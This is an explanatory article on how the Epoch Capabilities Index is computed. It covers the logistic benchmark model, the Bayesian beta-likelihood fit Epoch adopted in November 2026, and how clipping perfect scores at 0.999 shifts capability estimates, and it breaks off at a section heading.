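# How the treatment of perfect scores affects Epoch's Bayesian capabilities index

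## What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single number for an AI model's general capability, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from the model's scores on many tests. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 17 November, Tim H (2026) argued that the index depends on how Epoch treats scores of 100%. The statistical model Epoch adopted earlier that month cannot use such scores, so Epoch first lowers them to 99.9%.

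Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects data on AI, and its *Making sense of AI* gives its purpose as helping people understand the technology from a neutral perspective. Its money comes largely from donors. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists, among others, grants from Open Philanthropy of $6.9 million in April 2023 and $4.1 million a year later. Epoch launched the index in October 2025 with nearly 40 tests. The next month, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gave the full mathematics behind the index and the results of applying it to Epoch's data. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded that paper and employs two of its five authors. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index is a separate product to which Epoch holds full rights.

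### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually by the share of tasks a model gets right. GSM8K, for instance, consists of school arithmetic problems, and FrontierMath of very hard mathematics. Each benchmark is informative only for a while, because models of very different ability can all score 0% if the tasks are too hard for them, or close to 100% if the tasks are too easy. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models that would both get 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable. They also note that OpenAI's later o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense.

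A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near 100%. Epoch AI says this usually takes one to three years, so no single benchmark can show whether AI improved faster in 2026 than in 2023. The models of 2023 would fail most of the tests that are still hard, while older tests can't measure further progress because the models of 2026 already score near 100% on them.

The index gets around this problem by putting many benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a plain-language companion to the paper, compares the idea to chess, where both players and puzzles have Elo ratings. Every AI model gets a number for its capability, and every benchmark gets a number for its difficulty in the same units. A formula uses these two numbers to predict the model's score on the benchmark.

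### The curve

The formula, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it, is a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve common in statistics:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ECI − difficulty)))

The expected score, written μ, is a fraction between 0 and 1. ECI is the model's capability, while difficulty and slope are properties of the benchmark. Difficulty is the ECI value at which a model should score 50%, because when ECI equals difficulty the exponent is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the formula gives one half. Slope sets how fast the expected score climbs as ECI rises. Ho and colleagues interpret it as reflecting how widely the tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty. The curve is steep if the tasks are about equally hard, because a model that can do one can do nearly all of them, and shallow if the benchmark mixes easy tasks with very hard ones, because models master them gradually.

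Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
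| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model at ECI 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both benchmarks. Multiplying that gap by the slope gives 0.37 on WeirdML, which the formula converts to 59%, and 0.97 on ARC-AGI, which it converts to 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models at 140 and 150 much more sharply than WeirdML does, by 47 percentage points compared with 20. (The table's 25% for the model at 140 on ARC-AGI comes out as 24% with the rounded slope of 0.21; Epoch presumably used the unrounded slope.)

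The steep benchmark also saturates sooner. Epoch's table stops at an ECI of 150, but the same formula predicts that a model at 165 would score 98.4% on ARC-AGI and a model at 175 would score 99.8%. This ten-point increase in ECI raises the expected score by only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 47 in the middle of the curve. The expected score approaches 100% as ECI rises but stays below it at every finite ECI.

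The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* measures the same loss in ECI points. It divides the typical scatter of scores around a benchmark's curve by the curve's steepness at a given score. The result is the uncertainty about a model's ECI if that score were the only evidence. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, a score of 50% implies an ECI of around 161.6, give or take about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The uncertainty grows a little more than fivefold because the steepness of a logistic curve at expected score μ is slope × μ × (1 − μ), which falls from 0.25 × slope at 50% to 0.0475 × slope at 95%. The post warns that its curves come from a very simplified model, and the exact figures shouldn't be relied on too heavily, but the fivefold increase follows from the curve's shape alone if the scatter is constant.

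### How the benchmarks link up

No model has taken all the benchmarks. Models from 2023 mostly have scores on old tests and models from 2026 mostly on new ones, so the fit has to compare them through models that took several. In an invented example, benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on X, so A's capability equals X's difficulty. Model B scores 73% on X, which by the formula places B ten points above A. B also scores 27% on Y, so Y's difficulty is ten points above B's capability. Model C took only Y and scored 50%, so C is ten points above B and twenty above A, although A and C have no test in common.

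In practice nobody knows the slopes beforehand, and the scores are noisy, so different chains of comparison disagree. The fit therefore finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the whole table of scores. The original version used least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between actual and predicted scores, with a small penalty to keep the estimates from becoming extreme. It covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks with 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairings. From these scores it estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, 255 numbers in all.

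A model thus had around seven scores on average, so a single score can carry a lot of weight. Each score is the average over a whole benchmark. Item response theory, the method from educational testing that Epoch drew on, normally uses right and wrong answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues used averages because the answers to individual questions aren't available for many benchmarks. They point out that, as a result, arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty makes it count about twice as much, even though the underlying data are the same.

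### The scale and its two fixed points

The formula uses only the difference between ECI and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding 100 to every ECI and every difficulty therefore leaves each predicted score unchanged, as does doubling every ECI and difficulty while halving every slope. Because the data can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, someone has to choose both.

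The paper set its scale using a benchmark, giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.65, which is hard to interpret. For the index, Epoch instead set the scale using two well-known models, called anchor models. It stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, much as the Celsius scale was set by the freezing and boiling points of water.

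Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values meaningless by themselves and compares the index to Elo, which also has no maximum. A model with an ECI of 150 is not "15% more capable" than one with 130, just as 30 °C is not twice as hot as 15 °C. Differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on the logistic curve being the right one, since a different S-shaped curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

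Some reference points help in judging how much a few points matter:

- The best score at any given time has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). For models without reasoning Epoch AI found 6 points a year.
- When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time.
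- Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported. The previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, stood at 169.

At 14 points a year, the 5-point gap between those two models is equal to about four months of progress. A technical choice that moved a leading model's score by 2 or 3 points would be equal to around two months, which is enough to matter when several companies are close together at the top.

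A model's score can also change when Epoch adds other models or benchmarks, because it fits all the data jointly. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on Alexander Barry, who leads the team behind the index. By 11 November it was 169. New data and the change in statistical method may both have contributed to the rise.

### Can one number do this?

A single scale makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and they generally do. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories.

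The exceptions follow a pattern. Greg Burnham ran a principal components analysis, which looks for the few underlying patterns that explain most of the variation, on nearly the same data. The second pattern he found, after general capability, was strength at coding combined with weakness at vision and mathematics, which he called "Claudiness". The 2025 fit showed traces of this too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. A highly specialised model can get a low ECI while being excellent in its own field, and a model's score depends partly on which benchmarks it was tested on.

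### What goes into the index

The set of benchmarks has grown steadily. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven additions to the index in July 2026 alone. The index now draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch runs some of the tests itself, including FrontierMath, and takes other scores from outside leaderboards. It also uses scores that AI developers reported for their own models, mostly on older benchmarks such as GSM8K, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Current models have long saturated these older benchmarks, but they are still useful at the lower end of the scale because models from 2023 could solve only part of them.

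A model needs at least four scores to be included in the index, and Epoch leaves out models from before 2023 because there is too little data on them. When a model has several scores on the same benchmark, for example from runs with different amounts of thinking time, Epoch keeps only the highest because it wants to capture the upper end of what the model can do.

Epoch then rescales some of the scores. Blind guessing scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so Epoch counts 25% as 0. It also lowers the score that counts as 1 when it knows that a benchmark contains faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its Tiers 1–3, so the highest score a model could properly reach was 57%, which Epoch counts as 1. A perfect score in the index is exactly 1 after this rescaling, so it does not always mean that a model answered every question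 correctly.

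## The Bayesian model Epoch adopted in November 2026

Until November 2026, Epoch estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by finding the one set of values that best fitted the scores. The new model estimates how probable different sets of values are. It uses the same logistic curve but makes a different assumption about how actual scores scatter around it, which is why perfect scores now need special treatment.

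### The earlier fit

The earlier method was the least-squares fit from the Rosetta Stone paper. The quantity that Ho and colleagues minimized was

loss = sum of (score − μ)² + penalty

The penalty grows with the square of the parameters, at a strength of 0.1. The optimizer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them until the loss stops falling, which takes a few seconds.

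In least squares, a gap of a given size adds the same amount to the loss anywhere on the curve. If the curve predicts 98% and the model scores 100%, the gap of 0.02 adds 0.0004, the same as a gap between 50% and 52%. Least squares can therefore use a perfect score without adjustment.

A fit like this gives one number per model, with no error bar. To get error bars, Ho and colleagues moved each model's capability away from its best-fit value until the loss had risen by 5%, and used the size of that move as the bar. They did the same for benchmark difficulties. The bars are much longer for the newest and hardest benchmarks, on which most models still score near zero, so they do show which estimates are more uncertain. But the 5% threshold doesn't correspond to a stated probability. It is also a share of the total loss, so adding scores for other models raises it and lengthens the bar of a model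 whose own scores haven't changed.

The public index already had 90% intervals before the switch. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, at 136.6, with an interval from 133.0 to 138.0.

### Why Epoch changed it

Epoch announced the new method on 4 November. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Álvarez and Barry (2026) wrote that its uncertainty estimates are better justified and that it allows direct comparisons between AI models. A week later, Bogaart and colleagues illustrated the second advantage with two of Epoch's new estimates, a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. They wrote that the old method, which they called frequentist, could not produce such statements.

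The design predated the announcement. Barry had written a series of posts on the index as an independent statistician before he joined Epoch in May 2026 to manage it (*Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*). By the end of August, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had rebuilt an earlier Bayesian version of the index that Barry had made. Its *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) follows Barry's approach to modeling noise in scores and uses the same software that Epoch now uses.

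Bogaart and colleagues also compared scores before and after the switch. For models stronger than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in early 2023, scores moved by about 1 point on average, and no leading model's score changed notably. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 1 point is a little under a month of progress. This is reassuring about the switch as a whole, although a few models could have moved by several points. The comparison also includes only one version of the new method, so it can't show how much the new scores depend on choices within that method.

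### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian model starts with a prior, which states how plausible each possible value of an unknown quantity is before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood then states how probable the observed data would be if the unknown quantities had particular values. Multiplying the two, and rescaling the result so that all the probabilities add up to 1, gives the posterior. This states how plausible each value is once the data are in:

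posterior ∝ prior × likelihood

Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, plus a few numbers that describe the noise, from benchmark scores alone. It makes no assumption about how capability relates to a model's release date, its developer or the computing power that went into it.

### How scores scatter around the curve

The likelihood specifies how far a score is likely to fall from its expected value. Epoch uses a beta distribution, which covers only values strictly between 0 and 1. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 fall outside that range, so Epoch first clips all scores to [0.001, 0.999].

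A beta distribution has two parameters, usually called a and b, and its density at a score y is proportional to

y^(a−1) × (1 − y)^(b−1)

Epoch sets them from the expected score μ and a second number φ, the precision, which says how tightly scores cluster around μ:

a = μφ and b = (1 − μ)φ, where φ = (1 − 4σ²) / (4σ²)

Here σ is the noise parameter of the benchmark. The formula for φ looks odd, but Epoch chose it to make σ easy to interpret. The mean of a beta distribution is a / (a + b), which here is μφ / φ = μ, so scores are centred on the curve. Its variance is μ(1 − μ) / (φ + 1). Adding 1 to φ gives

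φ + 1 = (1 − 4σ² + 4σ²) / (4σ²) = 1 / (4σ²)

so the variance is 4σ²μ(1 − μ), and the standard deviation is its square root:

standard deviation = 2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

At an expected score of 50%, the square root is one half and the standard deviation is exactly σ. The standard deviation shrinks towards both ends of the curve. If σ is 0.1, φ is 24, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90%, and 2 points at 99%. A gap of 2 points is therefore a fifth of a standard deviation at 50% but a full standard deviation at 99%, whereas least squares counted the two gaps equally.

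The shrinking noise is partly realistic, because noise from luck alone would shrink in the same way. On a benchmark of n independent questions, luck would give a standard deviation of √(μ(1 − μ)/n). This agrees with the model's formula when n = 1/(4σ²), so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to the luck in a test of 25 questions. On a benchmark with 500 questions, luck alone would give a σ of about 0.02. Any noise above that must come from other sources, such as differences in how people ran the test, or models being better or worse at one kind of task than their ECI implies.

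*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an outside rebuild of the index, gave each model four skill scores instead of one and predicted left-out scores much better than a one-number version did. Part of that gain probably comes from including human test-takers, whose strengths differ from those of AI models far more than AI models differ among themselves. Even so, the result suggests that much of what a one-number index has to treat as noise is specialisation.

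Each benchmark has its own σ, which the fit learns from the data. The more closely a benchmark's scores follow the curve, the smaller its σ and the more it influences the estimated capabilities of the models tested on it. In the old fit, a score on an erratic benchmark had as much influence as a score on a reliable one with the same slope.

A hypothetical score shows how the likelihood affects the estimate of a model's capability. Suppose a model scores 72% on WeirdML, which has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08, and σ is 0.1. If the model's ECI is 150, its expected score is 59% and the beta density at 72% is 1.9. At an ECI of 157, the expected score is 72% and the density is 4.3. At 165, the expected score is 83% and the density is 1.7. If all three ECI values were equally plausible before the score was known, 157 is now more than twice as plausible as either of the others.

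A second benchmark would give a second set of densities, which the fit multiplies by the first. When several benchmarks agree, the range narrows quickly. Multiplying treats each benchmark as independent evidence, so two benchmarks that test nearly the same thing make the range narrower than it should be.

### The priors

Epoch fits the model on a raw scale and converts the results to ECI values at the end. The priors all refer to the raw scale. Several are lognormal, which means the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This keeps the quantity positive, as slopes and noise levels have to be.

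| Quantity | Prior | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of each model | Uniform(−50, 50) | All values in the range equally plausible |
| Difficulty of each benchmark | Uniform(−50, 50) | All values in the range equally plausible |
| Slope of each benchmark | LogNormal(0, τ_α) | Median 1, spread τ_α |
| τ_α, the spread of slopes | LogNormal(ln 0.5, 0.5) | Median 0.5, probably between 0.19 and 1.3 |
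| σ of each benchmark | LogNormal(ln σ_median, τ_σ), between 0 and 0.5 | Typical value σ_median, spread τ_σ |
| σ_median, the typical noise | LogNormal(ln 0.1, 0.5) | Median 0.1, probably between 0.04 and 0.27 |
| τ_σ, the spread of noise levels | LogNormal(ln 0.5, 0.5) | Median 0.5, probably between 0.19 and 1.3 |

("Probably" here means with 95% probability, calculated from the stated distributions.)

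The flat priors on capability and difficulty are very wide. A typical slope is 1 on the raw scale, while WeirdML and ARC-AGI have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 on the ECI scale. If those two are typical, one raw unit equals roughly 5 to 12 ECI points, and the priors allow a range of hundreds of ECI points. The limits of that range should hardly affect the estimate for a model with several scores in the middle of the curve. The penalty in the old fit instead favoured smaller values everywhere, much as a bell-shaped prior would.

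The priors on slope and noise are hierarchical, so the fit also estimates from the data how much benchmarks differ from one another. If the spread of slopes τ_α is 0.5, about 95% of benchmarks should have slopes between 0.38 and 2.7. Suppose only five models have taken a new benchmark, and their scores suggest a slope of 6. Five scores are weak evidence, and the other benchmarks indicate that such steep slopes are rare, so the fit gives a lower slope. With fifty scores, the benchmark's own data would determine the slope. The noise levels work the same way. The upper limit of 0.5 on σ keeps φ above zero, as the beta distribution requires. It is also the largest standard deviation that scores between 0 and 1 can have, which occurs when half are 0 and half are 1.

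The model uses two constraints to fix the scale, which could otherwise be shifted and stretched freely. The difficulties must add up to 0, which fixes the location, and the slopes must multiply to 1, which fixes the unit. Ho and colleagues had fixed both with a single benchmark, WinoGrande. The new constraints use all the benchmarks, so no single benchmark's noise affects the whole raw scale.

### Sampling the posterior

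With 264 models and 59 benchmarks, the posterior covers about 440 unknown quantities: a capability for each model, three numbers for each benchmark, and the three shared ones in the table. No formula gives the posterior directly, so Epoch has a computer draw thousands of complete sets of values, with each region of possibilities turning up in proportion to its posterior probability. One draw might put a benchmark's difficulty and the capabilities of the models that took it a little high, and the next might put them all lower.

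Epoch fits the model with PyMC, a software package for Bayesian models, and an algorithm called NUTS (the No-U-Turn Sampler), which samples possible parameter values in a long chain of steps. Because capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated, the default settings need about 12,000 draws in each chain. Epoch therefore runs a short pilot of 1,000 draws per chain, after 1,000 tuning steps, to measure the correlations. The main run uses these correlations to choose better steps, and needs only 500 tuning steps and 1,000 draws in each of four chains. Epoch says the shortcut saves time without changing the results.

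Every fit has to pass three checks:

- The algorithm must report no divergences, which are numerical failures that suggest it has missed part of the posterior.
- The effective sample size must be at least 400 for every quantity. Successive draws resemble each other, so 1,000 of them contain less information than 1,000 independent ones, and this figure estimates how many independent draws they are worth.
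- A statistic called R-hat must be at most 1.01. It compares the differences between chains with the variation inside each, and a value near 1 means that all four chains have found the same answer.

If a run fails, Epoch repeats it with up to 16,000 draws per chain, and as a last resort returns to the default settings with up to 32,000. These checks catch errors in the computation. A fit could pass all of them with a badly chosen likelihood or clipping limit, because the chains can converge even when the model is wrong.

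### From draws to published scores

Epoch converts each draw to the ECI scale separately, using the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If C is a model's raw capability in a given draw, its ECI in that draw is

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Sonnet)

The published score is the mean of these values over all the draws. The published range is a 90% credible interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those values, and doesn't have to be symmetric around the mean.

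The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no interval because the formula gives them exactly 130 and 150 in every draw. Their raw capabilities are as uncertain as those of other models, and the conversion passes that uncertainty on to the other models' scores. Suppose that in one draw Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a raw capability of 1.0, GPT-5 has 3.0 and a newer model has 5.4. The newer model's ECI is then 130 + 20 × 4.4/2.0 = 174. If GPT-5 has 3.2 in another draw and the other two are unchanged, the newer model's ECI is 130 + 20 × 4.4/2.2 = 170. The effect grows with distance from the anchors, so it is largest for the strongest and weakest models in the index. Any choice that changes the estimate for either anchor can also shift every other published score.

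This problem does not affect comparisons between two models. The conversion stretches every model's score in a draw by the same factor, so it never changes which of two models is ahead. To find the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, Epoch only has to count the draws in which Astra is ahead. In a standard run of 4,000 draws, a probability of 72% means Astra is ahead in about 2,880. Counting is also more accurate than checking whether two published intervals overlap. If two models were tested on many of the same benchmarks, an error in the estimated difficulty of one of those benchmarks moves both scores in the same direction, so the gap between the models can be known more precisely than either score.

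A 90% credible interval is easier to interpret than the old error bars because it has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the model's assumptions. Those assumptions include everything Epoch decided before the fit. If a different clipping limit would change an AI model's score by 3 points, the interval would not reflect that, because every draw uses the same limit.

### The rule for including models

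According to Epoch's documentation of 1 December 2026, a model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling. Epoch keeps all of a qualifying model's scores, including any near 0 or 1. Ho and colleagues had required only that a model have scores on more than three benchmarks, whatever the scores were, and found that varying this minimum made little difference to their results.

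The FAQ on Epoch AI's leaderboard still had the looser wording on 5 December, with a minimum of four benchmark evaluations and no condition on the scores. But it had changed the requirement for Epoch's domain-specific indices, which each cover a single field such as mathematics or software engineering. On 17 November, Epoch required results on at least two benchmarks in the field. By 5 December, it required scores between 5% and 95% on at least two.

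Epoch tightened one such rule within three weeks of Tim H's post. It may have tightened the general rule then too, in which case his analysis covered a somewhat different set of models from the one in the December documentation. Or the condition may have been part of the Bayesian model from the start, in which case the leaderboard's wording is out of date. The clipping limit of 0.999 also comes from the documentation of 1 December, two weeks after the post.

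## Why the limit placed on a perfect score matters

Epoch lowers a perfect score to 0.999 because its likelihood can't use the value 1. A limit of 0.99 or 0.9999 would also solve that problem, but the choice of limit determines how strongly a perfect score counts as evidence of capability. The likelihood depends on the log-odds of the score, ln(y/(1 − y)), which grow without bound as the score approaches 1, so even limits less than one percentage point apart can have very different log-odds.

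The published formulas are enough to work out how this happens and roughly how large the effect is for a single model. The examples below are illustrative calculations from those formulas, not results from Epoch or from Tim H's analysis. Unless stated otherwise, they use a σ of 0.1, the centre of Epoch's prior for a typical benchmark, which gives a φ of 24.

### The density at exactly 1

With the normalizing factor included, the beta density of a score y is

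f(y) = Γ(φ) / [Γ(μφ) × Γ((1 − μ)φ)] × y^(μφ−1) × (1 − y)^((1−μ)φ−1)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The fraction at the front makes the total probability equal 1.

At y = 1 the last factor becomes zero raised to the power (1 − μ)φ − 1, so the density is zero if that power is positive and infinite if it is negative. The density is finite and nonzero only if the power is exactly zero, which requires μ = 1 − 1/φ. Kim, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Scale-Location-Truncated Beta Regression*, point out that even one score of exactly 0 or 1 therefore makes the model unusable without some modification. More data doesn't help, because the fit multiplies the densities of all the scores, and a single zero or infinity makes the whole product zero or infinite. Until version 3.2-0, betareg, a popular package for fitting such models, returned an error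 if the data contained a 0 or a 1, as Kosmidis and Zeileis (2024), in *Extended-support beta regression for [0, 1] responses*, note.

### How a score pulls on the estimate

Taking the logarithm turns the products into sums:

ln f(y) = ln Γ(φ) − ln Γ(μφ) − ln Γ((1 − μ)φ) + (μφ − 1) ln y + ((1 − μ)φ − 1) ln(1 − y)

Most of these terms contain either the score or the expected score, but not both. The only part that contains both is

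μφ × [ln y − ln(1 − y)] = μφ × (log-odds of y)

The actual score affects the fit's comparison of two possible expected scores only through its log-odds. These are 4.6 at a score of 0.99, 6.9 at 0.999 and 9.2 at 0.9999. Each extra nine adds about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, so the log-odds grow without limit as the score approaches 1.

The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to μ gives the pull of a score, meaning how quickly the likelihood rises as the expected score rises:

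pull = φ × [log-odds of y − m(μ)], where m(μ) = ψ(μφ) − ψ((1 − μ)φ)

ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ, and m(μ) is the average log-odds of the scores the beta distribution would produce at that expected score. A score above this average pulls the expected score up, and a score below it pulls it down. Ribeiro and Ferrari (2020), in *Robust estimation in beta regression via maximum Lq-likelihood*, derive the same expression for beta models in general and show that it is unbounded as y approaches 0 or 1.

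Suppose a model's expected score on a benchmark is 95% and it answers every question correctly. The average log-odds at 95% are 3.4, so if the limit is 0.99, the pull is 24 × (4.6 − 3.4), or about 29. For the same answers, the pull is 84 if the limit is 0.999 and 140 if it is 0.9999.

### One perfect score under three limits

Suppose a model has a perfect score, and its expected score is either 95% or 99%. The table gives the density of the clipped score under each possibility. The last column divides the density under 99% by the density under 95%, which shows how strongly the score supports 99%.

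| Clipping limit | Density if μ = 95% | Density if μ = 99% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 11.5 | 105 | 9.1 |
| 0.9999 | 7.4 | 616 | 83 |

With a limit of 0.99, a perfect score is no evidence for either expected score, 0.99 or 0.95. With Epoch's limit of 0.999, it favours 0.99 by about nine to one, and with a limit of 0.9999, by about 83 to one. The log-likelihood gives a likelihood ratio equal to a constant times the odds y/(1 − y) raised to the power φ × (0.99 − 0.95), where y is the limit and the power is 0.96 here. The odds at the three limits are 99, 999 and 9,999, so each added nine multiplies the odds by about 10 and the ratio by about 10^0.96, or 9.1.

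By comparison, a binomial model of the number of right answers doesn't require choosing a limit for a perfect score, because it treats a perfect score as an ordinary outcome. Suppose a benchmark has 45 independent questions. An AI model with a 99% chance of answering each one correctly gets all 45 right with probability 0.99^45, or 64%. With a 95% chance on each, the probability is 10%, so a perfect score is 6.4 times as likely at 99% as at 95%.

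In a binomial model, a perfect score is stronger evidence when the test has more questions. Getting 25 out of 25 right favours an expected score of 99% over one of 95% by 2.8 to one, while getting 100 out of 100 right favours it by 62 to one. For the same comparison, a perfect score with a limit of 0.999 is as strong as about 54 correct answers in a row, and with a limit of 0.9999 about 107. A σ of 0.1 corresponds to the luck in a 25-question test, so Epoch's limit gives a perfect score more weight than luck alone would justify. A limit near 0.997 would match the 25-question ratio in this comparison, but no single limit would match it for every benchmark and every pair of expected scores.

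The size of the benchmark also determines how much the log-odds rise between one mistake and none. On a test of 45 questions, going from 43 right to 44 raises the log-odds from 3.1 to 3.8. A perfect score, clipped at 0.999, raises them to 6.9, an increase more than four times as large. On a test of 500 questions, the log-odds are 5.5 for 498 right, 6.2 for 499 and again 6.9 for a clipped perfect score, so the last two increases are about the same size. Epoch's limit therefore suits a benchmark of around 500 questions quite well, but on a small benchmark it makes the difference between one mistake and none look very large.

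### Where the density turns from vanishing to exploding

In the table, the density falls from row to row if the expected score is 95% and climbs steeply if it is 99%. The switch happens at the one value where the density at 1 is finite:

μ = 1 − 1/φ

With φ at 24, this threshold is 95.8%. As y approaches 1, the density shrinks towards zero if the expected score is below the threshold and grows without bound if it is above.

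The density explodes near 100% because scores have so little room above the average. At an expected score of 99%, the model's standard deviation is 2 percentage points, but scores can exceed the average by at most 1 point. To keep the average at 99% with that much scatter, the beta distribution has to put most of its probability very close to 100% and balance it with a long tail of lower scores. It gives a 44% probability to scores above 99.9% and 26% to scores above 99.99%. On a real test of 45 questions, the only possible score in either range is 100%. The density is smooth in a region where actual scores come in steps, and the clipping limit determines where in that region a perfect score is placed.

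Without a limit, a perfect score would rule out every expected score below the threshold, however many other scores supported one. As the score approached 1, it would also favour the higher of any two expected scores above the threshold by an ever larger factor. The only expected score left would be 100%, which the logistic curve reaches only at an infinite ECI. The clipping limit keeps the estimate finite, so unlike the limits of Epoch's flat priors, it can't be a harmless technical detail.

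### What the limit means in ECI points

If the perfect score is the only evidence, the likelihood peaks where the pull is zero, which is at the expected score μ for which m(μ) equals the log-odds of the clipped score. With limits of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999, the peak is at 97.4%, 98.8% and 99.3%. Under the logistic curve, the log-odds of the expected score divided by the slope gives the distance above the benchmark's difficulty. With a slope of 0.1, the distances are 36, 44 and 49 ECI points.

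These distances grow more slowly than the log-odds of the clipped score, and a fifth nine would add only about 3 more points. The choice of limit still matters, because the 13 points between the first and third limits equal nearly a year of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Other scores normally keep the estimate from moving this much, however.

A smaller σ makes the estimate more sensitive, because φ multiplies the pull:

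| σ | φ | Threshold | Limit 0.99 | Limit 0.999 | Limit 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.25 | 81.0% | 27 points | 32 points | 36 points |
| 0.1 | 24 | 95.8% | 36 points | 44 points | 49 points |
| 0.05 | 99 | 99.0% | 42 points | 54 points | 61 points |

(The last three columns give the best-fitting distance above the benchmark's difficulty, again with a slope of 0.1.)

The three limits place the model within a 9-point range when σ is 0.2 and a 19-point range when σ is 0.05. σ has a much larger effect on the likelihood ratio. In the comparison between 95% and 99%, each nine added to the limit multiplies the ratio by 1.6 when σ is 0.2 and by about 9,000 when σ is 0.05. The clipping limit therefore matters most on the benchmarks whose scores follow the curve most closely, which is awkward because the Bayesian model is designed to give those benchmarks the most influence.

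A shallow slope also widens the range, because the same change in log-odds covers more ECI points. If σ were 0.1 on both benchmarks in Epoch's illustration, moving the limit from 0.99 to 0.9999 would shift the best-fitting ECI by 6 points on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) and by 16 points on WeirdML (slope 0.08).

The limit matters more because near-perfect scores carry very little information about capability. With a slope of 0.1 and a σ of 0.1, one standard deviation of noise in the score corresponds to 4 ECI points when the expected score is 50%, 9 points at 95%, 20 points at 99% and 63 points at 99.9%. These figures already account for the smaller noise that Epoch's model assumes near the top. With constant noise, the loss of precision would be much worse.

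A perfect score shows that a model is unlikely to be weak, but not how strong it is, because a slightly better model and a vastly better one would both get everything right. The binomial likelihood therefore rises with ECI and then levels off, without ever falling. The beta likelihood of a score clipped at Epoch's limit instead peaks when ECI is 44 points above the benchmark's difficulty, then drops to 45% of the peak at 60 points and 7% at 80 points. It falls because a very capable model should score even higher than 99.9%, which makes the clipped score slightly lower than expected.

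A perfect score can therefore lower a model's estimate if its other scores place it high enough. For example, if ARC-AGI, with its difficulty of 145.4, has a σ of 0.1, a perfect score clipped at 0.999 fits best with an ECI of about 167. That score would raise the estimate of a model whose other scores put it at 155, but slightly lower the estimate of one at 174, the current record. The best-fitting ECI would be 163 with a limit of 0.99 and 169 with a limit of 0.9999. Raising the limit always makes the pull on the expected score more positive.

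### The same score in a least-squares fit

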